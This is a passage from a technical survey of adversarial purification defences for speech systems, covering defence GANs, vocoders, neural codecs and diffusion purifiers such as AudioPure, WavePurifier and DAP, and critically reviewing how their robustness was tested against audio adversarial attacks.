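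The tests used three oblivious attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack and a black-box genetic algorithm targeted DeepSpeech, and the attack of Qin and colleagues targeted Lingvo, another recogniser. After purification, word error rates were 5.4%, 4.0% and 7.3% respectively. Ordinary audio compression did slightly better against the genetic algorithm (3.8%) but much worse against the other two attacks (17.4% and 19.3%).

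Esmaeilpour and colleagues then tried BPDA and found it effective against their purifier, but they give no error rates for it. They report only that the search had to run 2.37 times longer for DeepSpeech and 3.12 times longer for Lingvo to bring the errors back to roughly their earlier level. The defender therefore adjusted to the attack, whereas an adaptive test requires the attacker to adjust to the final defense. An attacker could repeat the attack against the longer search, and the Defense-GAN results suggest that a longer search may also copy more of the perturbation.

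Two later versions mainly tried to make the GAN more stable. The class-conditional generator tended to collapse during training, which makes a GAN's output less varied, and a purifier cannot rebuild sounds that its generator no longer makes. *Cyclic Defense GAN Against Speech Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) added a second generator and discriminator. Its search first finds a latent vector whose output resembles the input, then refines it until the two generators' outputs agree more closely. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) went back to one generator but trained it against five discriminators, with a loss based on Sobolev spaces, a class of smooth functions. This version estimates the phase from the generated spectrogram, so the input's phase no longer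 bypasses the generator.

Each paper covers six attacks on three recognisers, including attacks built to survive playback in a room. Word error rates ranged from 7.4% to 17.4% for the cyclic version and from 3.3% to 6.8% for the Sobolev version. However, the cyclic version got only 71% to 73% of sentences entirely right. Neither paper reports an attack that uses gradients through the generator. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that purifiers that filter the input are often less reliable because they obfuscate gradients. But a latent search can also obfuscate gradients.

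Both papers also retest the class-conditional version. The table gives word error rates for the two attacks that all three papers share.

| Purifier | Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepSpeech | Qin and colleagues' attack, Lingvo |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, original test | 5.37 | 7.26 |
| Class-conditional, retested against the cyclic version | 16.75 | 11.51 |
| Class-conditional, retested against the Sobolev version | 14.52 | 14.46 |
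| Cyclic | 8.19 | 9.45 |
| Sobolev | 4.21 | 5.86 |

The same purifier made 1.6 to 3.1 times as many errors when its designers retested it on other recordings. Its original figures are better than those of the cyclic version that was meant to improve on it. Differences of a few points between these purifiers therefore mean little. The results tables also have no row for clean speech, so readers can't tell how much damage the purifiers do without an attack.

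### When the generator cannot rebuild the word

Wu and colleagues built a speech version of Defense-GAN to compare with AudioPure, using WaveGAN, a GAN that generates waveforms directly. They trained WaveGAN on spoken digits for 100 epochs and put the latent search in front of their keyword classifier. Accuracy was 8% on clean recordings and 0% after either 10 or 70 PGD steps.

On clean recordings, the classifier scored 100% without the purifier but only 8% with it, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The purifier evidently failed to reconstruct the digits in a form that the classifier could recognise. Because the attack could lower accuracy by only eight more points, the 0% score under attack is weak evidence about how well a defence GAN that could rebuild speech would resist attack.

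Wu and colleagues put the failure down to differences between images and audio. One such difference is sensitivity to timing, which also affects denoiser losses on individual samples. If the search compares waveforms sample by sample, as Defense-GAN compares pixels, it can prefer silence to a good copy of the right word that is slightly out of step. Suppose the original x and a shifted copy x′ have equal energy and the shift leaves them uncorrelated. Then

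‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² = 2‖x‖²

while silence has an error of only ‖x‖². The spectrogram versions are less exposed to this problem.

### Resynthesis with a vocoder

A vocoder rebuilds speech without any search. Speech synthesisers use vocoders to turn a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands are spaced to match human hearing, into a waveform. As a purifier, a vocoder V computes g(x) = V(Mel(x)), so the downstream model never receives the input waveform directly. Before their work on denoisers, Joshi and colleagues tried this in 2021 by placing Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder trained as part of a GAN, in front of a speaker-recognition system.

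The mel spectrogram drops phase and merges neighbouring frequencies, so any part of the perturbation that affects only those details disappears. But many speech models start from similar features. The four verification networks that Bai and colleagues attacked, for example, all take 80 frequency bands as input. An attack on such a network works by changing the energy in those bands, and the vocoder receives much the same changes. To remove them, the vocoder has to turn a slightly abnormal spectrogram into normal speech, which it may partly do because it was trained on clean recordings.

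Both steps are differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate through a vocoder just as through a denoiser. Parallel WaveGAN also takes random noise as an input, which may force the attacker to average gradients over several runs. Resynthesis also lowers sound quality. Bai and colleagues attribute the degraded audio of an earlier purifier to the vocoder at its end.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses speech into a sequence of code numbers and decodes them back into sound. An encoder E turns each short stretch of audio into a vector e, a quantiser Q replaces e with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and a decoder D turns the resulting sequence of entries into a new waveform. The purifier is therefore g(x) = D(Q(E(x))). Codecs often use several codebooks in sequence, each encoding the error left by the previous ones.

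Quantisation can remove a perturbation completely, which a denoiser rarely does. Each codebook entry cⱼ has a cell around it, the set of vectors closer to it than to any other entry. If the perturbation moves e but leaves it in the same cell, the quantiser picks the same entry and the decoder's input doesn't change. But if e starts near the edge of its cell, a very small perturbation can make the decoder's input jump from cⱼ to another entry. Smaller cells preserve more of the speech but put the edges closer to e.

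The same step also blocks gradients. The output of Q is constant inside a cell, so its derivative there is zero, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the recording is zero too. PGD updates its input using the sign of that gradient, so it would never move from its starting point. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the codec withstands the attack.

The people who train codecs face the same obstacle, because the encoder cannot learn from a zero gradient. Their usual solution is the straight-through estimate, which keeps the real quantiser in the forward pass and replaces its Jacobian with the identity in the backward pass. An attacker can do the same:

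∇ₓL ≈ J_Eᵀ J_Dᵀ ∇_zL

Here z is the decoded waveform, and J_E and J_D are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. This is BPDA applied to one layer. The estimate is reasonable because Q(e) is close to e in a good codec, and a codec trained this way already includes the code for it. An attacker could instead make the quantiser smooth by replacing the hard choice with a weighted average of the codebook entries, with more weight on nearer entries.

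Bai and colleagues tested three pretrained codecs in front of a speaker-verification network. The gradient attacks, all oblivious, were PGD under two norms and MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD that accumulates momentum across steps. For these attacks, the table gives equal error rates in percent, averaged over runs of 10, 50 and 200 steps. For FAKEBOB, it gives the share of impostors that the system accepted.

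| Codec | No attack | MI-FGSM | PGD, L2 | PGD, L-infinity | FAKEBOB accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 59.08 | 63.67 | 59.70 | 76.60 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50 | 7.77 | 7.63 | 6.68 | 5.67 |
| DAC | 1.70 | 13.72 | 13.52 | 11.12 | 3.33 |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35 | 7.82 | 7.95 | 7.73 | 2.40 |

The codecs cut the error from about 60% to between 7% and 14%. Purification and verification together took less than 2% of the recording's duration on a graphics processor. The remaining errors seem to have different causes. DAC barely affects verification on ordinary recordings but removes less of the attack. AcademiCodec has an error of 5.35% without an attack, so most of its error under attack probably comes from the damage it does to voices anyway.

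Longer attacks sometimes did less harm. With DAC in front of the network, the error fell from 18.9% after 50 steps of MI-FGSM to 14.5% after 200, whereas without a codec it rose from 69.4% to 81.2%. The extra steps probably fitted the perturbation more closely to the network alone, and the codec undid some of that fit. An attacker who optimised through DAC would avoid this problem.

Sound-quality measurements on attacked speech illustrate how thoroughly a codec rebuilds the signal. After SpeechTokenizer, the ratio of the original waveform to the distortion was −1.35 dB, so the distortion had more energy than the part of the signal that matched the original. Whisper still transcribed most of the words correctly, with a word error rate of 10.1%, compared with 4.7% for the attacked recordings without a purifier.

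Bai and colleagues also ran an adaptive test with gradients through the purifier, but they report no codec results for it. Every purifier they report had at least twice the error it had under the oblivious version of the same attack. The codec figures of 7% to 14% therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't take the codec into account.

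## Diffusion purification of a waveform

Diffusion purification adds a known kind of noise to the recording, enough to drown out a small adversarial perturbation, and then removes the noise with a network trained to remove exactly that kind. This is meant to avoid two problems with other purifiers. A denoiser can fail because the perturbation is unlike the noise in its training data, and a GAN can fail because it cannot rebuild the word. In diffusion purification, the output still follows the original recording, so the network only has to restore detail.

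### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to generate data by undoing a fixed process that turns data into noise. Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020), in *DiffWave*, built one for waveforms. Each step of the forward process turns the recording down very slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, an independent random number for every sample, drawn from a bell curve:

xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) · xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ · ε

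Here ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the small number βₙ sets how much of it step n adds. The list of all the β values is the noise schedule. Because sums of Gaussian noise are also Gaussian, a single formula gives the result of the first n steps:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε, where ᾱₙ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₙ)

The first term is the original recording x₀ at reduced volume, and the second is noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − ᾱₙ). DiffWave's model of spoken digits has 200 steps, over which β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After all 200 steps, the recording has 36% of its original amplitude, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.93 on a scale where full amplitude is 1.

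The forward process has nothing to learn. Training concerns only a network ε_θ that looks at a noisy recording and estimates the noise in it. The trainer picks a clean recording, a random step n and random noise ε, mixes them with the formula above, and adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₙ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) ε, n)‖²

The network also receives n, which indicates how much noise to expect. To estimate the noise well, it has to separate noise from speech, so it learns what clean recordings are like without labels or transcripts.

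The reverse process uses this estimate to go back one step at a time:

xₙ₋₁ = (xₙ − βₙ/√(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε_θ(xₙ, n)) / √(1 − βₙ) + √β̃ₙ · z

where z is fresh noise and β̃ₙ = βₙ(1 − ᾱₙ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱₙ). It may seem odd to add noise while removing it. At step 3 of DiffWave's schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0245. If the network's estimate is perfect, the subtraction removes half of that and leaves 0.0122. The step then adds fresh noise of 0.0122. Independent noises add by their squares, so the total is 0.0173, which is the level the network expects at step 2.

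DiffWave generates a new recording by starting from pure noise and running all 200 reverse steps. Listeners rated the quality of its digits 3.39 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for real recordings and 2.03 for digits from WaveGAN. WaveGAN is the generator that failed to rebuild digits in Wu and colleagues' test of a defence GAN.

### From generating to purifying

The reverse process can also start partway, from a real recording. Kong and colleagues added six kinds of noise to test clips, including a running tap and a man miaowing, and fed the noisy clips into the reverse process at step 25. Of these noises, the network had trained only on white noise, which the forward process adds. They published the cleaned audio without measurements.

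Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this idea into a defence for image classifiers called DiffPure. It takes a diffusion model that someone has already trained on clean images and uses it in three stages:

1. Add noise to the input with the one-line forward formula, going straight to step n*.
2. Run the reverse process from step n* back to 0.
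3. Give the result to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues express the amount of noise as t*, the fraction of the whole forward process, so t* = n*/N for a model with N steps. They reasoned that a perturbation is a small local structure, so a modest amount of noise smooths it away but preserves the object's overall shape. The reverse process then fills in detail using what the model learned about clean images. Both processes draw random noise, so the same input gives a slightly different output each time.

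### AudioPure's design

AudioPure (Wu et al., ICLR 2023) applies the same method to speech commands. Its authors include Nie and Chaowei Xiao, who also worked on DiffPure, and Wei Ping, who also worked on DiffWave.

The purifier is DiffWave's existing model of spoken digits, trained on 31,158 one-second clips from *Speech Commands*. It is unconditional, so it receives only the noisy waveform and the step number. DiffWave also has versions conditioned on a spectrogram or a label, but these would suit a purifier badly because the only spectrogram available comes from the attacked recording, and the label is what the classifier has to predict.

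By default, AudioPure uses n* = 3. DiffWave's schedule spaces 200 values evenly between 0.0001 and 0.02, so βₙ is simply 0.0001 × n, and

ᾱ₃ = 0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.9994

The noise therefore has a standard deviation of √0.0006, or about 0.024, which is about twelve times the L-infinity budget of 0.002. The recording keeps 99.97% of its amplitude. DiffWave runs only three of its 200 steps here, so it generates almost nothing and works mainly as a denoiser for faint white noise.

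Wu and colleagues could not use DiffPure's equations as they stood. Nie and colleagues treat diffusion as a continuous process in which time t runs from 0 to 1, with the reverse equation

dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2∇ₓ log pₜ(x)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

Here pₜ is the distribution of recordings at noise level t, and dw̄ is a tiny amount of random noise. The gradient of log pₜ, called the score, points towards more probable recordings, and the network's estimate of it is −ε_θ/√(1 − ᾱ). The continuous form lets a tester compute attack gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory. But when Wu and colleagues converted DiffWave to this form, the output still contained a lot of noise and classification accuracy fell.

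One cause was that the continuous equation adds fresh noise with variance βₙ at each step, whereas DiffWave uses the smaller variance β̃ₙ. Earlier work on images had found that the two variances gave similar results. On DiffWave's schedule, β̃ₙ is close to βₙ × (n − 1)/(n + 1). The two differ by only 2% at step 100, but β̃ₙ is half of βₙ at step 3 and a third at step 2, so the mismatch is largest in the few steps that a purifier runs. In the step 3 example above, the larger variance would leave noise of 0.0212, when the network was trained on 0.0173. Wu and colleagues replaced βₙ with β̃ₙ.

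The other cause was DiffPure's smooth formula for the noise level, ᾱ(t) = exp(−∫β(s)ds), where β(t) is linear. The formula approximates a model with many small steps, but it is inaccurate near t = 0 for a model with only 200 steps. If β(t) runs between DiffWave's first and last values, the formula gives a noise level of 0.027 after three steps, about 12% more than the network was trained on at that step. Wu and colleagues instead copied DiffWave's values into the equations. With both corrections, the purifier in effect runs DiffWave's original steps.

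Protection varies with the classifier. After 70 PGD steps at the 0.002 budget, Wu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 79% to 85% with four spectrogram classifiers and 70% with one that takes the waveform directly. These figures may not hold under a stronger attack. Because the purifier also depends on the kind of recording, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffWave on a dataset of four longer keywords before testing it there. Accuracy was then 91% on clean recordings and 61% after ten attack steps, compared with 100% and 0% without a purifier.

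Fine-tuning DiffWave on digits perturbed to change their spectrograms as much as possible did not help. Robust accuracy after 70 steps was 82%, compared with 84% for the original model.

The purifier is slow because each reverse step runs the whole network. On a desktop graphics processor, processing a one-second clip took 0.10 seconds without the purifier, 1.02 seconds with three steps and 2.68 seconds with ten. AudioPure at its default setting therefore barely keeps up with live speech. Nie and colleagues list slow purification as a main limitation of DiffPure, which they consider unsuitable for real-time tasks.

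### What falling KL divergence proves

The theoretical case for adding noise rests on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and grows as it becomes easier to tell which distribution a sample came from. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean inputs after noising to time t, and qₜ the distribution of attacked inputs after the same noising. Nie and colleagues proved that the divergence between them can only fall as t increases:

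∂D(pₜ‖qₜ)/∂t = −½ β(t) · E ‖∇ log pₜ(x) − ∇ log qₜ(x)‖² ≤ 0

The expectation is over clean inputs x with noise added. It is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Wu and colleagues repeat the proof for AudioPure and conclude that more of the perturbation disappears as n* increases.

A divergence close to zero would be a guarantee, since nothing the reverse process or the classifier does afterwards can make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) uses this reasoning to infer from the converging distributions that the denoised examples are likely to be similar. But the theorem shows only that the divergence decreases, not how small it is after three steps.

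The theorem also holds for any two distributions. Adding noise makes recordings of "six" and "seven" more alike in the same way, which is why too much noise destroys the word. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the perturbation to vanish before the speech does; the reason to expect this is that the perturbation is small.

Finally, the theorem compares whole populations of recordings, while an attacker needs only one recording to be misclassified. For a single recording x and its attacked version x + δ, the change is easy to calculate. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WavePurifier*, a purifier for speech recognition, point out that the KL result does not give the distance between the two. If both receive the same noise, it cancels out and the distance is

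‖√ᾱₙ (x + δ) − √ᾱₙ x‖ = √ᾱₙ ‖δ‖

Guo and colleagues correctly conclude that forward noising narrows the gap, but AudioPure's three steps narrow it by only 0.03%. The noise hides the perturbation but removes almost none of it.

It doesn't even hide it very well in a statistical sense. With independent noise, the clean and attacked clips become two Gaussian clouds of possible recordings, and the divergence between them is

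D = ᾱₙ ‖δ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₙ))

At the full L-infinity budget, where ‖δ‖ is 0.253, the centres of the two clouds are 0.253/0.0245, or about 10, standard deviations apart. Someone who knew x and δ could tell from one noisy clip whether it contained the attack, with an error rate below one in a million. The noise is twelve times larger than the perturbation at each sample, but it is random and mostly cancels when someone adds up the evidence across the clip, while the perturbation doesn't. Bringing the two centres within one standard deviation of each other would take about 35 forward steps, far more than AudioPure can use.

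A classifier isn't given x or δ, so this calculation doesn't show that the attack will succeed. The reverse steps may remove the pattern along with the noise, or the noise may disrupt an attack that relies on fine detail. But the attacker chooses δ because the classifier responds to it, and noise at this level does not by itself rule out that response. Wu and colleagues also certify individual recordings with a separate method, randomised smoothing, but with at least twenty times as much noise.

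Nie and colleagues give a second theorem that does cover single inputs. It bounds the distance between the clean input x and the purified output x̂. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/ᾱ − 1) · C + γ · C_s

where γ = ½ ln(1/ᾱ), C depends on the length of the input and the chosen confidence level, and C_s limits the size of the network's score. The last two terms grow with the noise, which supports keeping t* small. However, the first term is the full size of the perturbation and never shrinks, so the bound is lowest when the purifier does nothing. It is also loose for audio. For a one-second clip and the noise of three DiffWave steps, the middle term alone is about 4.4 at 95% confidence, while the perturbation is at most 0.253. The theorem explains the cost of adding noise, but gives no evidence of a benefit.

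### Choosing the number of steps

The defender chooses n* by experiment. Wu and colleagues attacked AudioPure with ten PGD steps at four L-infinity budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation of the added noise in the top row.

| Budget | n* = 0 | n* = 1 | n* = 2 | n* = 3 | n* = 5 | n* = 7 | n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level | 0 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
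| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

One step works best at the smallest budget, and accuracy falls with each further step, to 67% at ten. At the largest budget, one step gives no protection, and accuracy rises to 69% at five steps. The default of three steps is close to the best value at the three smaller budgets but 16 points below it at the largest. A defender who doesn't know how loud the attack will be therefore has to give up some accuracy against faint attacks to prepare for louder ones.

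The best noise level rises more slowly than the perturbation budget. When the budget rises eightfold, from 0.002 to 0.016, the best noise level rises only about fourfold, from 0.010 to 0.039. More noise would probably hide the larger perturbation better, but it would also hide more of the word. In another test with five steps, accuracy was 67% at a budget of 0.02, 42% at 0.03, 14% at 0.04 and 0% at 0.05. Perturbations of 0.03 already distort the audio noticeably, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden could not use the upper end of that range.

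At ten diffusion steps, accuracy hardly depends on the attacker's budget, ranging from 63% to 68%. The noise itself may have already ruined most of the recordings that the classifier gets wrong. Wu and colleagues report accuracy on clean recordings of 100% at one step, 97% at three and 96% at five, so the damage would have to grow quickly after five steps. Alternatively, ten attack steps through so much random noise may be too few to make use of a larger budget. The figures fit this explanation too, since accuracy at ten diffusion steps is a point higher at a budget of 0.008 than at 0.002, whereas true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget because a stronger attacker can always use the weaker attacker's perturbation.

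A longer attack might also change the ranking of n* values. With three diffusion steps and a budget of 0.002, accuracy fell from 89% after ten PGD steps to 84% after seventy. The 94% accuracy with one diffusion step was measured only against ten PGD steps. A purifier that adds less noise leaves more of the perturbation under the attacker's control, so it could lose more accuracy as the attack gets longer.

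Nie and colleagues found the same trade-off for images. As t* increased, accuracy on clean images always fell, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. On small photographs, the best t* was about 0.075 for an L2 attack, 0.1 for an L-infinity attack and 0.15 for an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding to it. The best setting depends on the type of attack as well as on its size. This weakens the claim that a purifier works against unknown attacks, since someone still has to choose t*. When they compared all three types, Nie and colleagues used a compromise value of 0.125 throughout.

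The right n* also depends on the task. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) find that two forward steps are enough to stop targeted attacks on whole sentences, but note that the effect of the number of steps is still poorly understood.

### Waveform or spectrogram

The keyword classifier takes a spectrogram, which a designer could treat as an image and purify with an image diffusion model, much as DiffPure does. Such models need inputs of a fixed width and height, but recordings vary in length, so Guo and colleagues cut the spectrogram into square pieces, purify them and join them again. DiffWave consists of convolutions along the waveform, so it can handle any length directly.

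To compare the two approaches, Wu and colleagues trained an image diffusion model, called DiffSpec, on mel spectrograms of the same digits. The attacker used gradients through the purifier in both cases. The table gives percent accuracy after 10, 30 and 100 PGD steps.

| Purifier | Clean | L-infinity, 10 | L-infinity, 30 | L-infinity, 100 | L2, 10 | L2, 30 | L2, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
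| DiffWave (waveform) | 97 | 89 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 83 | 84 |
| DiffSpec (spectrogram) | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 | 74 | 58 | 49 |

After 100 attack steps, the waveform purifier, DiffWave, had 84% accuracy under both L-infinity and L2 attacks, while DiffSpec had 71% and 49%. Wu and colleagues write that DiffWave did consistently better, but DiffSpec was ahead on clean recordings and after ten L-infinity steps, so a test that stopped there would have favored the wrong purifier. DiffSpec's accuracy under L2 attack was still falling, from 54% after 50 steps to 49% after 100, so its true accuracy under that attack is probably lower.

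Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a spectrogram contains much less information than the waveform it is made from. This can be only part of the explanation, because the classifier behind the waveform purifier also takes a mel spectrogram, so it doesn't receive the discarded information in either design. The extra information could still help the purifier itself. DiffWave runs before the conversion, so it can use phase and fine timing, which may make speech easier to separate from noise.

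But DiffWave and DiffSpec differ in more than their type of input. DiffWave is a large pretrained audio model, while Wu and colleagues trained DiffSpec from scratch with an architecture made for images of 32 × 32 pixels. The two models share a noise schedule, but spectrogram values and waveform samples have different scales, so the same number of steps may not mask the perturbation to the same degree. Noise added to the waveform also spreads evenly over all frequencies, even though the perturbation may be uneven. Guo and colleagues make use of this unevenness by purifying different frequency bands of the spectrogram to different degrees.

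The attack may also have worked better against one design than the other. A lower accuracy for DiffSpec could mean that it lets more of the perturbation through, or that its gradients are easier to follow. DiffWave's nearly equal results under the two norms do not settle the question, because the L2 attacker has the larger budget and should do at least as well.

A later design, *DualPure* (2024), combines the two approaches. It first disturbs the perturbation in the waveform, then runs an unconditional diffusion model on the frequency features. It reports gains of about 6.3% against white-box attacks and 1.1% against black-box attacks on speech commands. Diffusion on a spectrogram may therefore work well enough after the waveform has been disrupted, and DiffSpec's poor results may not apply to every spectrogram purifier.

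## Diffusion purifiers for sentences, speaker verification and deepfake detection

A keyword classifier only has to choose among a few words, so a purifier can remove much of the detail in a recording before accuracy falls. By contrast, a speech recogniser needs nearly every sound in a sentence, a verification system needs the details that separate one voice from another, and a deepfake detector needs faint artefacts that a purifier may smooth away. Designers have tried to protect these details by giving the diffusion model extra information, varying the amount of noise, and leaving some recordings unpurified, but they have mostly tested these methods against oblivious attacks.

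### Transcribing whole sentences

Kühne and colleagues put AudioPure's waveform purifier in front of DeepSpeech and tested it on 900 sentences from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech. They ran the unconditional diffusion model for one to five steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for up to 5,000 iterations and targeted one fixed phrase for each sentence length, such as "open all doors" for the shortest.

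The table gives their results for the 300 longest sentences, which last six to seven seconds. Character accuracy is 100% minus the character error rate, which is like WER but counts letters instead of words. The last column gives the share of attacked recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as the attacker wanted.

| Purification steps | Character accuracy, clean | Character accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
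|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1 | 24.7 | 94.3 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 35.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 57.9 | 43.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 52.2 | 44.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 0 |

One purification step almost eliminates the attacker's sentence but doesn't recover the speaker's. Without a purifier, 94% of the attacked transcripts are the attacker's sentence about a restaurant reservation, yet they score 25% because any two English sentences share some letters in roughly the same order. A score of 40% to 45% after purification is therefore closer to that of an unrelated sentence than to DeepSpeech's usual 86%. At five steps, clean and attacked recordings score almost the same, mostly because the purifier has damaged the clean ones.

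Part of the damage may come from the choice of diffusion model. It has the same 200 steps and noise schedule as Kong and colleagues' model of one-second spoken digits, so it was probably never trained on sentences.

The attack was also easy to disrupt because Carlini and Wagner's method keeps lowering the loudness limit, so the final perturbation only just works. The noise from a single purification step, with a standard deviation of 0.01, was enough to break the attack in nearly every case. Kühne and colleagues call the attack white-box, but it uses gradients only from DeepSpeech. An attacker who expected the noise could accept a slightly louder perturbation or include the purifier in the search.

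Kühne and colleagues also use the purifier to detect attacks. They transcribe each recording before and after two steps of purification, and flag it if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds 57%. This catches 94% to 98% of attacked sentences but flags 19% to 24% of clean ones, because the purifier changes their transcripts too.

Guo and colleagues designed WavePurifier for sentences of about five seconds. They fine-tuned an image diffusion model on spectrograms of clean speech and applied it to spectrogram pieces of 256 × 256 values. The model receives no transcript or other condition. It purifies each piece three times, and the system keeps a different frequency band from each result. By default, it uses 56 diffusion steps for the band below 2 kHz and 40 each for the 2–4 kHz and 4–8 kHz bands. The system then restores the input's phase and runs an ordinary noise-reduction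 algorithm. As in the class-conditional defence GAN, reusing the phase lets part of the perturbation bypass the generative model.

Guo and colleagues had observed that strong purification disrupts the low-frequency resonances of speech, so it is a little surprising that their search assigned the most steps to the lowest band. Speech recognisers rely heavily on those frequencies, so the attack may have to concentrate there.

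Guo and colleagues tested 100 pairs of recordings and target sentences against each of three attacks. After purification, the average character error rate was about 10% for Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, 5% for the attack of Qin and colleagues on Lingvo, and 20% for SpecPatch, an attack on DeepSpeech designed to work across different sentences. The word error rate for SpecPatch was about 30%. Guo and colleagues count a purification as successful if the character error rate is below 25%, a generous standard that allows nearly a quarter of the characters to be wrong. By this standard, the success rates were 98%, 100% and 100%, respectively.

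Guo and colleagues chose the default steps because these steps gave the lowest average error on the same three attacks, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for new attacks. WavePurifier also beat DiffWave, but Guo and colleagues cut the recordings into chunks for DiffWave, assuming it needed a fixed length, although it can process recordings of any length.

None of the three attacks accounted for the purifier. When Guo and colleagues tried to compute gradients through WavePurifier, they ran out of memory on an 11 GB graphics card. They argue that an attack needing so much computation is impractical and outside their threat model. But in the same paper they measured the purifier's speed on a server with eight 48 GB cards, so suitable hardware was available. They also cite robust accuracy of about 70% for earlier diffusion purifiers under adaptive attack. This is indirect evidence at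 best, since it comes from other systems and tasks and is only as reliable as the gradients used in those attacks.

### Keeping the speaker's voice

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) introduced DAP, the first diffusion purifier for speaker verification. DAP uses DiffWave's architecture but also conditions the network on a spectrogram. At test time that spectrogram comes from the attacked recording, so DAP is trained on adversarial examples made with PGD and loses AudioPure's advantage of not needing any.

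The main tests used 1,000 pairs of recordings and two closely related 50-step attacks, L2 PGD and L-infinity BIM. The table gives equal error rates in percent for two versions of DAP, trained for 1,000 and 80,000 iterations, and for Gaussian noise with no denoising.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 91.68 | 92.13 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.005 | 1.55 | 5.61 | 2.90 |
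| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.28 | 3.73 | 2.48 |
| DAP, 1,000 iterations | 2.51 | 3.34 | 2.32 |
| DAP, 80,000 iterations | 1.25 | 7.09 | 2.07 |

DAP and plain noise both remove nearly all of the damage. The 1,000-iteration version of DAP is within 0.4 percentage points of the louder noise in every column. More training halved DAP's error on unattacked speech but doubled it under PGD, perhaps because a network that copies the voice more faithfully also copies more of the perturbation. In a second experiment, plain noise beat DAP against BIM at every attack length on the same verification network, but DAP did better on a different network.

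DAP's advantage is clearer in how the recordings sound. On PGD examples, its output scored 3.12 on wideband PESQ, compared with 1.56 for added noise. Five listeners judged 50 purified recordings and heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%. Better sound matters if people will also listen to the recording, but it does little for a verification system.

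Accounts differ on how DAP processes a recording. The 2023 paper describes the usual procedure of adding noise and then removing it, with a fast schedule of six reverse steps. In 2026, Bai and colleagues, a larger team that included all three of DAP's designers, wrote that DAP runs the reverse process on the attacked recording without adding noise first.

The published figures fit the later account better. If DAP added all the noise in its six-step schedule, the remaining share of the signal's energy would be

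ᾱ = 0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.65 ≈ 0.49

The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 0.72, thirty times what AudioPure adds, and would drown out most speech. The network would have to rebuild the voice largely from the spectrogram, which normally has no phase information. Yet the output waveform closely matches the original, and the matching part has about fourteen times as much energy as the distortion.

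Bai, Zhang and Li borrow an argument from image purification. They cite the theorem that adding noise makes clean and attacked recordings more alike, and infer that some step t* minimises the divergence between them. This argument does not apply if DAP skips the forward noising. Even with forward noising, it does not help to choose t*, because the divergence never rises as noise is added. The last step therefore always minimises it, but by then little of the speech is left.

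Bai, Zhang and Li state that the attackers in their tests were unaware of the defence, DAP. An adaptive attack should be feasible, since DAP runs its network only six times, while WavePurifier runs a larger model dozens of times.

Two successors addressed other weaknesses. TDAP, or textual-driven adversarial purification, also conditions on text. An attacker targeting speaker identity has no particular reason to alter the words, so the text may be a safer guide than the attacked spectrogram. TDP, a two-stage version, is faster because it purifies a compressed form of the mel spectrogram, but it needs a vocoder to turn the result back into a waveform. According to Bai and colleagues, the vocoder lowers the sound quality, so TDP loses some of DAP's advantage over plain noise. Their 2026 purifier, PnP, replaces the reverse process with learned noise.

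### Choosing the strength for each input

WavePurifier varies its purification strength by frequency, but both it and DualPure use the same procedure for every recording. DualPure's first stage processes the waveform, which leaves less work for the diffusion model that then operates on the frequency features. An adaptive attacker has to find a perturbation that survives both stages.

A fixed amount of noise is a compromise between faint and loud perturbations, as AudioPure's results at different budgets demonstrate. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, propose to set the amount separately for each input. Their method, SSNI, first estimates how far the input lies from clean data and then computes its noise level as

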